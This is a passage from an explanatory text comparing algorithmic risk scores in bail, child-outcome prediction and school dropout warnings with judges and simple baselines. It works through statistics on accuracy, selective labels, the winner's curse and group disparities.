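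A stronger objection is that COMPAS has purposes besides prediction. Age and past convictions cannot help a probation officer decide whether someone needs drug treatment or help finding work. Unlike a criminal record, those problems can change, and Holsinger and colleagues cite studies in which people whose risk scores fell over time were also less likely to be arrested again. The longer questionnaire may be worthwhile for an agency that plans treatment, even if it adds nothing to the prediction. This does little to justify it for a county that uses the score mainly to decide on release, as Broward County did.

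According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, Equivant said that the prediction uses only six inputs, not 137. Rudin and colleagues' reading of the documentation gives a larger number for the general score, with 26 questions behind three subscales, plus the two ages. The company may have counted summary figures where they counted questions. Either way, comparing 137 variables with two exaggerates the difference in complexity. If most of the questions never affected the prediction, it is less surprising that a short formula can match it.

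Equivant also said that COMPAS meets the usual standard for risk tools, an AUC of 0.70, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. ProPublica obtained 0.664 for the ten-point score, using a related measure that accounts for when people reoffended. Even if Equivant's figure is right, the standard is not demanding, because lay people can meet it too. Bansak calculated an AUC of 0.709 for the pooled votes of groups of twenty participants in Dressel and Farid's study, who were given seven facts about each defendant.

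None of these experiments tested the people who make the decisions. A judge sees a full case file, hears both lawyers and may never learn what a released defendant went on to do. Holsinger and colleagues point to research on probation staff who overrule a risk tool, usually to supervise someone more closely than it recommends. These overrides generally make the classifications less accurate. This suggests that professionals would have done no better than the Mechanical Turk participants, but the probation staff were adjusting a score they had already seen, and a judge deciding without one might make different mistakes.

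## Pretrial release: judges, short checklists and algorithms compared

The lay people in the Broward County experiments stood in for judges, who make the real decisions about release before trial. Judges are a harder baseline to measure because their decisions determine which outcomes we can observe. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for his hearings only if the judge releases him. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

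### How missing outcomes bias a comparison

Suppose 200 defendants have the same age and criminal record. Half have relatives in the courtroom who will help make sure they return, and 10% of the defendants in this group would miss a hearing if released. In the other half, 40% would. The judge sees the relatives, releases the 100 defendants who have them there and holds the other 100. The court's files contain no information about relatives.

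The files now show that 10 of the 100 released defendants missed a hearing. An analyst testing a checklist that would release all 200 sees no difference in the files between those released and those held, and so predicts 20 missed hearings, when the true number would be 50. The checklist appears to double releases while keeping the rate of missed hearings at 10%, but the rate would rise to 25%. The prediction would have been right if the relatives had made no difference, and the analyst cannot tell from the files whether they did. The files also don't show the judge's false positives, the 60 of the 100 held defendants who would have come back.

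*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways to deal with this. One uses differences in leniency between judges who get a similar mix of defendants because cases are assigned more or less at random. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 90 miss a hearing. An analyst can take the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, remove the 200 that a checklist rates riskiest, and count the missed hearings among the remaining 700. If there are fewer than 90, the checklist did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This method cannot test a rule that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

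Another method is to calculate bounds. In the example with the relatives, between 0 and 100 of the held defendants would have missed a hearing if released, so releasing everyone would lead to between 10 and 110 missed hearings. Bounds require no assumptions about what the judge saw, but they are narrow only when the judge and the checklist agree about most cases. The most reliable method is an experiment in which judges are shown a score in randomly chosen cases.

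### Select, regress and round

Analysts can also fill in the missing outcomes with a statistical model. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) did this in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* to compare judges with a checklist short enough to apply from memory. They used 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large American city between 2010 and 2015. The judges released 69% of these defendants without bail and set bail for the other 31%. The only risk the law there allowed them to consider was failure to appear in court.

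Their method for building a checklist has three steps:

1. Select. Start with no variables and keep adding whichever one most improves the prediction, up to a chosen number.
2. Regress. Fit a logistic regression to those variables alone, which gives each one a weight, such as 0.83 or 1.39.
3. Round. Rescale the weights so that the largest equals a chosen whole number, such as 10, and round the others. If the largest weight is 1.39, a weight of 0.83 becomes 10 × 0.83 ÷ 1.39 = 5.97, or 6 points.

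For bail, they skipped the selection step and built the following checklist from age and earlier missed court dates, which were already known to be strong predictors.

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One possible rule is to release anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 40-year-old who has missed two court dates has 10 points and is released, while a 19-year-old who has missed one court date has 14 points and must post bail. Under this rule, nobody over 50 needs bail, and neither does anyone who has never missed a court date.

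| Per 1,000 defendants | Judges | Checklist (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 690 | 840 |
| Required to post bail | 310 | 160 |
| Missed a court date | 133 | 136 |

The checklist would require bail from about half as many defendants as the judges did, with three more missed court dates per 1,000 defendants. Jung and colleagues describe this as detaining half as many defendants, but 45% of those who had to post bail eventually got out of jail. The judges' decisions therefore kept about 170 of every 1,000 defendants in jail, and the checklist would keep about 90 there if the same share could pay.

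A random forest, a complex model that averages many decision trees, used 64 facts about each case but did almost exactly as well as the checklist at every threshold. For nearly all of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases, some threshold would have produced both more releases and fewer missed court dates. The judges' main weakness was inconsistency. Some released more than 90% of defendants, while others released only half. As a group, the judges released young defendants with four or more missed court dates about as often as older defendants with one.

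These estimates depend on how Jung and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes. When the judge's decision matched the checklist's recommendation, they used the real outcome. Otherwise, they used a model's prediction based on the recorded facts. This assumes that the judge knew nothing else that mattered, which is the assumption that caused the error in the example with the relatives.

They checked it by repeating the estimate separately for each judge. The rate of missed court dates stayed between about 12% and 14%, even for judges who had agreed with the checklist in nearly 80% of cases. They also calculated how the estimated rate would change if judges had relied on a hidden fact. A fact that doubled the odds of release, and doubled or halved the odds of missing court, typically changed the rate by half a percentage point. A fact that tripled those odds changed the rate by about one percentage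 point.

A change of one percentage point would mean ten more missed court dates per 1,000 defendants, compared with 150 fewer people facing bail, so the case for the checklist still holds with hidden facts of this strength, though it might not with stronger ones. The relatives in the example change the odds of missing court sixfold and completely determine the judge's decision. The paper also gives no error rates by race or sex, so it doesn't test whether the checklist treats groups more equally than judges do.

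Jung and colleagues then applied the full procedure to 22 public datasets in which every outcome was known. Rules with at most five variables and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 0.87. Logistic regressions with all the variables did about as well. Random forests averaged 0.92, a small improvement but one that could matter in practice.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that a full model's scores follow a bell curve among people with the outcome, and another of the same width among people without it. Dropping variables and rounding weights then acts like adding random noise to each score:

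AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) ÷ √(1 + γ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores within each of the two sets of people. If the full model has an AUC of 0.90 and γ is 0.5, the simple rule has an AUC of 0.85. Across the 22 datasets γ averaged 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.88. The drop is small because noise changes the order of two people only when their scores were already close.

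### A randomised trial in Dane County

A checklist that beats judges on old records may still not improve their decisions, because judges can ignore it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that evaluators should therefore measure what a tool does to decisions and outcomes. They report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state adopted an algorithmic risk assessment, but note that states often adopt such tools alongside other reforms, which makes the tool's own effect hard to isolate.

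*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoided this difficulty by randomising. The trial used the Arnold Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is based on age and criminal history but not race or sex. The PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence from 1 to 6, and flags some people as at risk of violence. A formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return.

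A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Its statisticians have published detailed comparisons for 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases.

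Randomisation lets researchers compare judges with and without the score, even though nobody knows what people given cash bail would otherwise have done. The table is calculated from Imai and colleagues' counts.

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Some people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, so their bail was a false positive. The number of these false positives is unknown, but the difference between the two groups can be estimated. Because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. With the score, seven more of these people received a signature bond, so about seven fewer must have received cash bail. There were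 also 11 fewer signature bonds that ended in a new offence. Together, this is a reduction of fewer than 20 errors per 1,000 cases, which could easily be due to chance.

The published analysis (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more precise method. Showing judges the score did not significantly change their error rate, either overall or for white, non-white, male or female defendants. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not.

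### The score without the judge

No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. When the judge and the score agree, they are right or wrong together, so only disagreements affect the comparison. Among the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted 195 where the judge gave a signature bond and the score recommended cash bail, and 89 where the judge required cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond.

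The outcomes of the 195 are known because these defendants received signature bonds. If 30% of them committed a new offence, the same rate as among all defendants given signature bonds by these judges, following the score would have meant needless cash bail for the other 136. The outcomes of the 89 are unknown. Even if the judges imposed cash bail needlessly on all 89, the assumption most favourable to the score, the score would have produced 47 more false positives than the judges did. Under that assumption, the score would have produced more false positives unless more than half of the 195 had offended.

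The full analysis combines both halves of the trial, which gives tighter bounds, and also finds significantly more false positives from the score alone than from the judge alone. This result holds for non-white defendants and for men, but is unclear for white defendants and for women. For non-white defendants, the score's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that leads to a new offence, the judge alone is the better choice. At lower ratios the data don't show which is better, and the score alone was not clearly better at any ratio tested.

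The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges working alone imposed it in 25%. The extra flags alone would usually produce more false positives, which puts the PSA at a disadvantage in this comparison. The trial therefore shows that Dane County should not have handed decisions to the PSA at its existing threshold, but not that judges rank defendants better than the PSA does. The difference in thresholds also helps explain why the trial's results differ from those of Jung and colleagues, whose checklist used local data and a more lenient threshold than the judges did.

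Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Llama 3 produced more false positives than the judge in every group. This is weak evidence about how current models would perform, or how a model would perform if given the police account and other information available to the judge.

### Effects by race and sex, and the final results

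Even if the score doesn't change the judges' overall error rate, it could still affect some groups differently from others. The next table, again calculated from Imai and colleagues' counts, gives the share of each group that received a signature bond.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 77% | 75% |
| Non-white defendants | 73% | 74% |
| Women | 79% | 84% |
| Men | 74% | 72% |

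With the score, the gap between white and non-white defendants narrowed from about four percentage points to one, and the gap between women and men widened from about five to 12. Only 400 of the defendants were women, and differences of this size could be due to chance. Imai and colleagues' own estimates, which take account of risk, suggest that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards high-risk men, with little effect on racial differences. The researchers present the findings about sex as suggestive only.

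The final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found modest changes in decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But across all defendants, 28% of the group with scores committed a new offence, compared with 27% of the group without. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

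Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high PSA scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones, so the score gave judges little information. Bail also seemed to make little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way on either. This estimate also makes the error rates above less reliable, because they count cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even someone who would also offend on cash bail. If the estimate is right, perfect predictions would have improved few outcomes, and the county would have gained more from an alternative to bail than from a better score.

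In a memo titled *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county's policy manager, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), announced that judges would receive the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The county made this change before it had the final results, which came four years later. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as an advisory tool in use.

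### When a simple rule is less fair

Because a short checklist is easy to inspect, it is tempting to treat its disparity as the fair standard for judging a complex model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that this can be a mistake. Their theorem concerns a decision-maker who ranks people by some quality, such as the chance of attending court, and gives a limited number of places to those at the top. It has four conditions:

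- Among people with the same full set of facts, group membership makes no difference to the quality.
- One group is disadvantaged, meaning that the better a set of facts is, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people who have it.
- The rule is simple. It sorts people into cells by fixing some facts and ignoring the others, gives everyone in a cell the cell's average, and puts people of different quality together in at least one cell.
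- No two different sets of people have the same average quality by coincidence.

Short decision trees and rules that use only a few of the available variables fit this definition. Under these conditions, every simple rule has an alternative that is at least as good, however many places there are, on both the average quality of the people chosen and the share who come from the disadvantaged group. For at least one number of places, the alternative is better on both.

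Suppose a court has 60 places in a programme that lets defendants wait for trial at home, and 200 candidates, 100 from each group.

| | Chance of attending court | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, job | 95% | 60 | 20 |
| Clean record, no job | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| Missed court before, job | 70% | 12 | 25 |
| Missed court before, no job | 50% | 8 | 35 |

A simple rule based only on people's records would randomly select 60 of the 120 people with a clean record. The next table compares this rule with three others.

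| Rule for filling 60 places | Expected to attend | From the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 54.0 | 20 |
| Record, but disadvantaged people with a clean record and a job go first | 54.6 | 28 |
| Record and job | 57.0 | 15 |
| Record and group | 54.8 | 0 |

The rule in the second row improves on the simple rule in both respects, as the theorem implies. The simple rule ignored jobs, so the strongest disadvantaged candidates had no way to stand out.

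The last row illustrates another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results. When a rule ignores jobs, group membership becomes informative, because among people with a clean record, those in the advantaged group are more likely to have a job. A court that cared only about attendance could then do slightly better by favouring that group, but it would gain nothing from this if it knew who had a job. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in employers' callbacks widened after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. Employers may have used race as a substitute for the missing information.

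The theorem doesn't show that a complex model is fairer than a simple one. In the example, the full model, which uses both record and job, raises attendance but gives the disadvantaged group five fewer places than the simple rule. The better alternative uses each person's group membership, which the law may forbid when the groups are races. The improvement can also be small. "Fairer" here means a larger share of places for the disadvantaged group, so the theorem doesn't address false positive rates. Its first condition may fail, for instance if police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour.

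A simple rule is therefore still a useful baseline for disparity, but a model that matches it isn't necessarily fair, since both may overlook the same strong candidates. Adding information may not help those candidates either. In Broward County, adding neighbourhood data widened the racial gap in false positive rates.

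## Predicting children's lives: thousands of models against a one-variable regression

Courts predict only a few outcomes, mainly rearrest and missed hearings, and simple rules might predict those unusually well. Two projects used data on American children to test complex models on a much wider range of outcomes, including school grades, eviction and household income.

Both projects used the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, called Fragile Families until 2023. It follows children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, with a deliberately large share born to unmarried mothers. At birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, researchers interviewed parents and, at some ages, teachers and the children. They also visited homes to test and measure the children.

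### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues held a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, before releasing the data from age 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the main caregiver had been in job training.

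The organisers received valid predictions from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) put the best R² at about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is only 10% smaller than it would be if the model predicted the average grade for every child.

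The organisers' baseline was a regression with four variables that an expert picked. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best submissions were only somewhat more accurate than this regression, and many were less accurate.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, so combining submissions helped little. Teams also tended to make their largest errors on the same families, such as those that had been evicted or had a child with unusually high or low grades.

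Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers check whether a complex model beats simple models or experts in their own setting, and whether the improvement justifies the resources needed to build and understand it.

### From six outcomes to 484

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Salganik and colleagues used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the child ate breakfast. They turned the data from birth to age nine into more than 15,000 predictor variables.

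For each outcome, their software tried up to 340 pipelines. Each pipeline combined a way of rescaling the features, a rule for selecting between 1 and 50 of them, and one of 17 types of model, ranging from linear regression to neural networks. Trying different settings for each type brought the total to as many as 15,160 models per outcome. The baseline was a regression on one feature, which the software chose for its strong linear association with the outcome.

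The winning pipelines had a median R² of 0.03. Their median skill, here the winner's R² minus the baseline's, was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median R² was 0.35 but the median skill was only 0.06.

For 31% of outcomes, the winning pipeline was no better than predicting the average for everyone. The one-variable regression also beat the winning pipeline for 31% of outcomes, but not exactly the same ones. Diagnosed attention deficit disorder, for example, was fairly predictable, but the one-variable regression predicted it better than the winning pipeline. The table gives R² for this and some other outcomes.

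| Outcome at age 15 | Winning pipeline | One variable | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Free or reduced-price school lunch | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Diagnosed attention deficit disorder | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Ever suspended or expelled | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| School grades | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
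| Evicted in the past year | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

A difference of a few hundredths on one outcome could easily be due to chance, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single row. But for grades and for suspension or expulsion, the two methods' confidence intervals don't overlap. So a school predicting grades has some reason to try more than one variable, though with an R² of 0.17, its predictions for individual pupils would still have large errors.

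Outcomes about parents were easier to predict, with a median R² of 0.11, than outcomes about children, with a median of 0.02. Outcomes that combine several answers into a scale had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because some of the noise in individual answers cancels out.

On the five outcomes that also appeared in the Challenge, the automated software did about as well as the winning teams, so using software instead of experts does not seem to explain the low scores.

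In *The InterModel Vigorish*, Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025) object to using R² to compare gains across yes-or-no outcomes, arguing that it depends in unclear ways on how common the outcome is. They propose measuring how much someone who knows the better model's predictions could expect to win per dollar bet at odds set by the baseline. In their coin-toss example, the expected winnings are 24 cents per dollar. This measure also requires a stated baseline, so choosing a good one still matters.

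### The winner's curse and nested cross-validation

When software tests thousands of models and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose 340 pipelines all have a true R² of 0.03, and luck typically moves each measured R² up or down by 0.02. If each pipeline's luck were independent, the best would score about 0.09, three times its true value. In practice the effect is usually smaller, because pipelines tested on the same families share much of their luck.

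The Challenge had a mild form of this problem, since the organisers used the same families to identify the best submission and to report its accuracy. Salganik and colleagues think the effect was small. Cantrell and colleagues tested far more models, and avoided the problem with nested cross-validation, which uses different families for choosing a model and for scoring it:

1. Divide the 2,121 families into five groups, called outer folds. Set one aside, leaving about 1,697 families.
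2. Divide those 1,697 into five smaller groups, called inner folds.
3. Train every candidate model on four inner folds, about 1,357 families, and test it on the fifth. Repeat until each inner fold has served as the test once. The candidate with the highest R² across the five tests wins.
4. Retrain the winner on all 1,697 families and predict the outcomes of the families set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with each of the other outer folds set aside, then calculate one R² from all the predictions.

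The families in the outer fold are not used to choose the winning model, so a lucky win doesn't raise the final score. To prevent data leakage, the software also selected features separately within each training set. A different model can win in each of the five rounds, so the final R² measures how well the whole procedure works rather than any one model.

This also explains how skill can be negative even though the one-variable regression was among the candidates. Suppose the regression has a true R² of 0.04, and thousands of other models have a true R² of 0.03. With so many other models, one of them will often score higher than the regression on the inner folds by chance and be selected. It will then score about 0.03 on the outer fold, giving a skill of −0.01.

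The candidates also included a constant baseline, which usually scored worse than other candidates on the inner folds for the same reason. The worst result was for predicting whether the child's friends had tried drugs other than marijuana. The selected pipeline had an R² of −1.01, meaning its squared error was about twice that of predicting the average, while the one-variable regression had an R² of −0.03. An organisation with only a few thousand records can make the same mistake, and won't notice it if it reports the score it used to select its model.

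### How a stronger baseline changes the result

Height at age 15 was one of the few outcomes with both high accuracy and high skill. The winning pipeline had an R² of 0.62 and a regression on the child's sex alone had 0.33, so the skill was 0.29. When Cantrell and colleagues added a second variable by hand, the child's height at age nine relative to other children, the regression's R² rose to 0.62. For height as reported by the children themselves, adding that variable reduced the skill from 0.30 to 0.03.

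The pipelines' predictions apparently reflected little more than the tendency of tall nine-year-olds to become tall teenagers. Software that looks for the single best predictor can miss an obvious pair, and a person who knows the subject would probably have started with earlier height. Cantrell and colleagues examined only these two height measures this way, so the skill of 0.10 for grades might also shrink against a better baseline.

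In a Dutch competition, the choice of baseline mattered a lot, and the baseline with more variables was the weaker one. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023. They scored predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted births that happened) and recall (the share of actual births that a model predicted), which is high only when both are high.

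The best model using survey data had an F1 score of 0.76. A baseline that used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.25, and one that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child scored 0.64. The best model scored three times as high as the first baseline but only 19% higher than the second. Only 38% of the submitted models beat the second baseline.

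The first baseline scored lower than simply predicting a child for everyone, which would have an F1 of 0.36 because 22% of people in the survey had a child. This is partly because the baseline predicted a birth only when the probability was above 50%, which is rare for an outcome this uncommon. Several teams adjusted their thresholds to maximise F1, so some of the apparent gain over the baseline may come from the threshold rather than from better predictions.

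### Sample size, missing information and chance

The low skill that Cantrell and colleagues found may not apply to every organisation. They have so far used only half their sample, and plan to run the procedure on the other half after peer review. Even the full sample is small for 15,000 features. Complex models usually gain more from extra data than simple ones, and a government agency may have records on far more people.

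Agencies also often predict weeks or months ahead instead of six years. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families to find out why such predictions fail. Cantrell and colleagues cite this work to explain that long-range predictions are probably less accurate because small differences between people have more time to grow and more can happen in between. But the models that predicted six years ahead had the advantage of being tested on children of the same age in the same years as the training data. An agency has to predict for later years, when the patterns may have changed.

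Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that low scores are evidence that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if researchers can rule out other explanations, such as small samples and missing variables. The Dutch competition tested both explanations by letting some participants use government registers covering the target population of nearly six million people, with records on work, income, education, housing and family going back to the 1990s. The best model built on these registers had an F1 score of only 0.59.

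The same model scored 0.50 when Sivak and colleagues trained it on a sample the size of the survey. Training it on more people raised the score, but the gains were small after about 100,000 people. When both models predicted births for the same people, the survey model still had smaller errors than the model trained on millions of administrative records, mainly because the survey included a question about intentions.

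To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure for people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known. Even for this simulated population, the highest F1 a model could reach was between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers. Biological chance therefore explains only part of the gap between 0.59 and a perfect score. The rest could come from missing information, weak methods, or chance events outside the simulation, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

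### Registers, language models and other newer methods

The best models in both parts of the Dutch competition used boosted decision trees, a well-established method. Two newer approaches that had seemed well suited to long life histories scored slightly lower on the register data, each with an F1 of 0.57 compared with 0.59 for the boosted trees. One was a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained on sequences of life events. The other was a language model given further training on life histories written as text. The competition took place in 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best language models of late 2026.

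Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *LifeSentence*. They trained an existing language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given part of a person's history, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for boosted trees and 52.9% for logistic regression. It predicted both the event and the person's age at the time correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for boosted trees and 8.6% for logistic regression.

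The improvement in timing is large, but the baselines may have been weak. Liu and colleagues note that the other models failed to learn that the start of military service is almost always followed by its end, which a one-line rule would have captured. A fairer test would include such rules, along with typical ages for events such as finishing school. The task is also to predict which event comes next, assuming one does, while an agency usually needs to know whether a particular event will happen by a certain date.

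Ordinary regression has also beaten language models on survey data. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four small or mid-sized models with linear regression at predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries. The regression's average error was 1.37 points, and the language models' errors were larger.

Wei and Zhu tested whether predictions of 83 survey outcomes could improve estimates of population averages. Conventional models made a survey as precise as one with about 7% to 12% more respondents, while language models gave a smaller gain. By Wei and Zhu's approximate formula, this implies an R² of only about 0.07 to 0.11 for the conventional models. Such predictions can improve an average because the survey answers are used to correct their errors, but an agency acting on a prediction about one family has no such correction.

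Language models may help more by making new kinds of information usable. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Its comparisons with genetic data and expert assessments show that the essays contain useful information, but an agency would still need to check whether a simple formula could extract most of it.

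Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are another possibility. They are trained in advance on many different prediction problems, so they can work on a new table of data without a long search for the best pipeline. Cantrell and colleagues did not test them, and call their performance on data like these an open question.

### What low skill implies for bias

Cantrell and colleagues measured prediction but not disparity, so their results don't show whether the complex models treated groups more or less equally than the one-variable regressions. Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose each wrongly flags 100 of 2,000 families and misses the same number. They would have the same accuracy and skill even if one wrongly flagged 50 families in each of two equally sized groups and the other wrongly flagged 80 in one group and 20 in the other.

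Low predictive skill limits how much a complex model can improve overall fairness. Under the identity from Elzayn and Goldin described earlier, total unfairness is proportional to mean squared error when scores are calibrated across the population. Raising R² from 0.02 to 0.03, roughly the typical gain here, would reduce total unfairness by about 1%. One component of the total could still grow, as the gap in false positive rates did when neighbourhood data were added in Broward County.

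If a complex model predicts little better than the baseline and has a wider disparity, its developer cannot defend the disparity as necessary for accuracy. A narrower disparity may be a good reason to use the complex model even though it predicts no better.

The baseline also needs checking. The four-variable regression in the Challenge used the mother's race or ethnicity, and the one-variable regression for height used sex. Using these variables is reasonable for measuring how predictable an outcome is, but a lender or employer usually could not lawfully base decisions on them, so a bias assessment of their systems would need a different baseline.

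An average score can also hide which people a model fails. In the Challenge, the models' eviction predictions had large errors for families who were evicted and small errors for the rest. If a housing office used such predictions to offer help, it would miss many of the families who needed it, and groups with more evictions would have more families missed. The Future of Families sample includes many Black, Hispanic and low-income families, so researchers could use existing data to compare the errors of the complex and simple models by group.

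## School dropout in Wisconsin: individual scores against school averages

Most outcomes in the Future of Families data were hard to predict six years ahead. High school graduation is easier to predict, at least in Wisconsin, where the state spent a decade calculating a risk score for each pupil in the middle grades. The simple baseline here uses only information about the school and district, not the individual pupil.

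The state had first considered something close to that alternative. The Markup, an American technology newsroom, reports in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* that in 2011 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor rejected the request and cut school funding by nearly $800 million. In 2012 the department began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) instead.

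### How the system worked

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with more than 40 features. Some describe the pupil, including race, sex, test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, and whether the family's income is low enough for free or reduced-price lunch. Others describe the pupil's year group, such as its size and the share who are not white. Every year the department trained new models for each grade on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes it knew.

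The score, from 0 to 100, was a pupil's estimated chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, so a low score meant a high risk. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how a score became a label. Each score had a margin of error, usually about three points. Pupils were high-risk if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, low-risk if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise. Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils with the labels in red, yellow and green. High school counsellors mainly used the list to decide which new ninth-graders to see first.

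Perdomo and colleagues studied about 215,000 eighth-graders whose graduation outcomes were known. The table converts their rates into approximate numbers per 1,000 pupils.

| Label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk (green) | 830 | 805 | 25 |

The labels contain information. Of every 1,000 pupils, 110 were labelled red, and 33 of those did not graduate on time, compared with the seven or eight expected in a random group of that size. The scores' AUC was 0.80. But treating a red label as a prediction that the pupil won't graduate on time produces 112 errors per 1,000 pupils, while predicting on-time graduation for everyone produces 68. DEWS was still useful for ranking pupils by risk, much as Finley's tornado forecasts were useful even though always predicting "no tornado" would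 have been more accurate.

### False alarms and the withdrawal of the scores

In April 2023 The Markup reported that when DEWS predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. This false discovery rate is close to the 70% in the table. Much of it results from the threshold. A pupil with a score of 75 got a red label even though the model estimated a three-in-four chance that the pupil would graduate.

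The Markup also found that DEWS was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic pupils than about white pupils, and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. In the year before the report, 94% of white pupils, 82% of Hispanic pupils and 71% of Black pupils graduated on time. If a red label had a precision of 30% and a miss rate of 50% in every group, roughly the overall figures, then by Chouldechova's identity the false positive rate would be 7% for white pupils, 26% for Hispanic pupils and 48% for Black pupils. The difference in graduation rates would therefore produce a very large gap in false alarms even if a red label were equally precise for every group.

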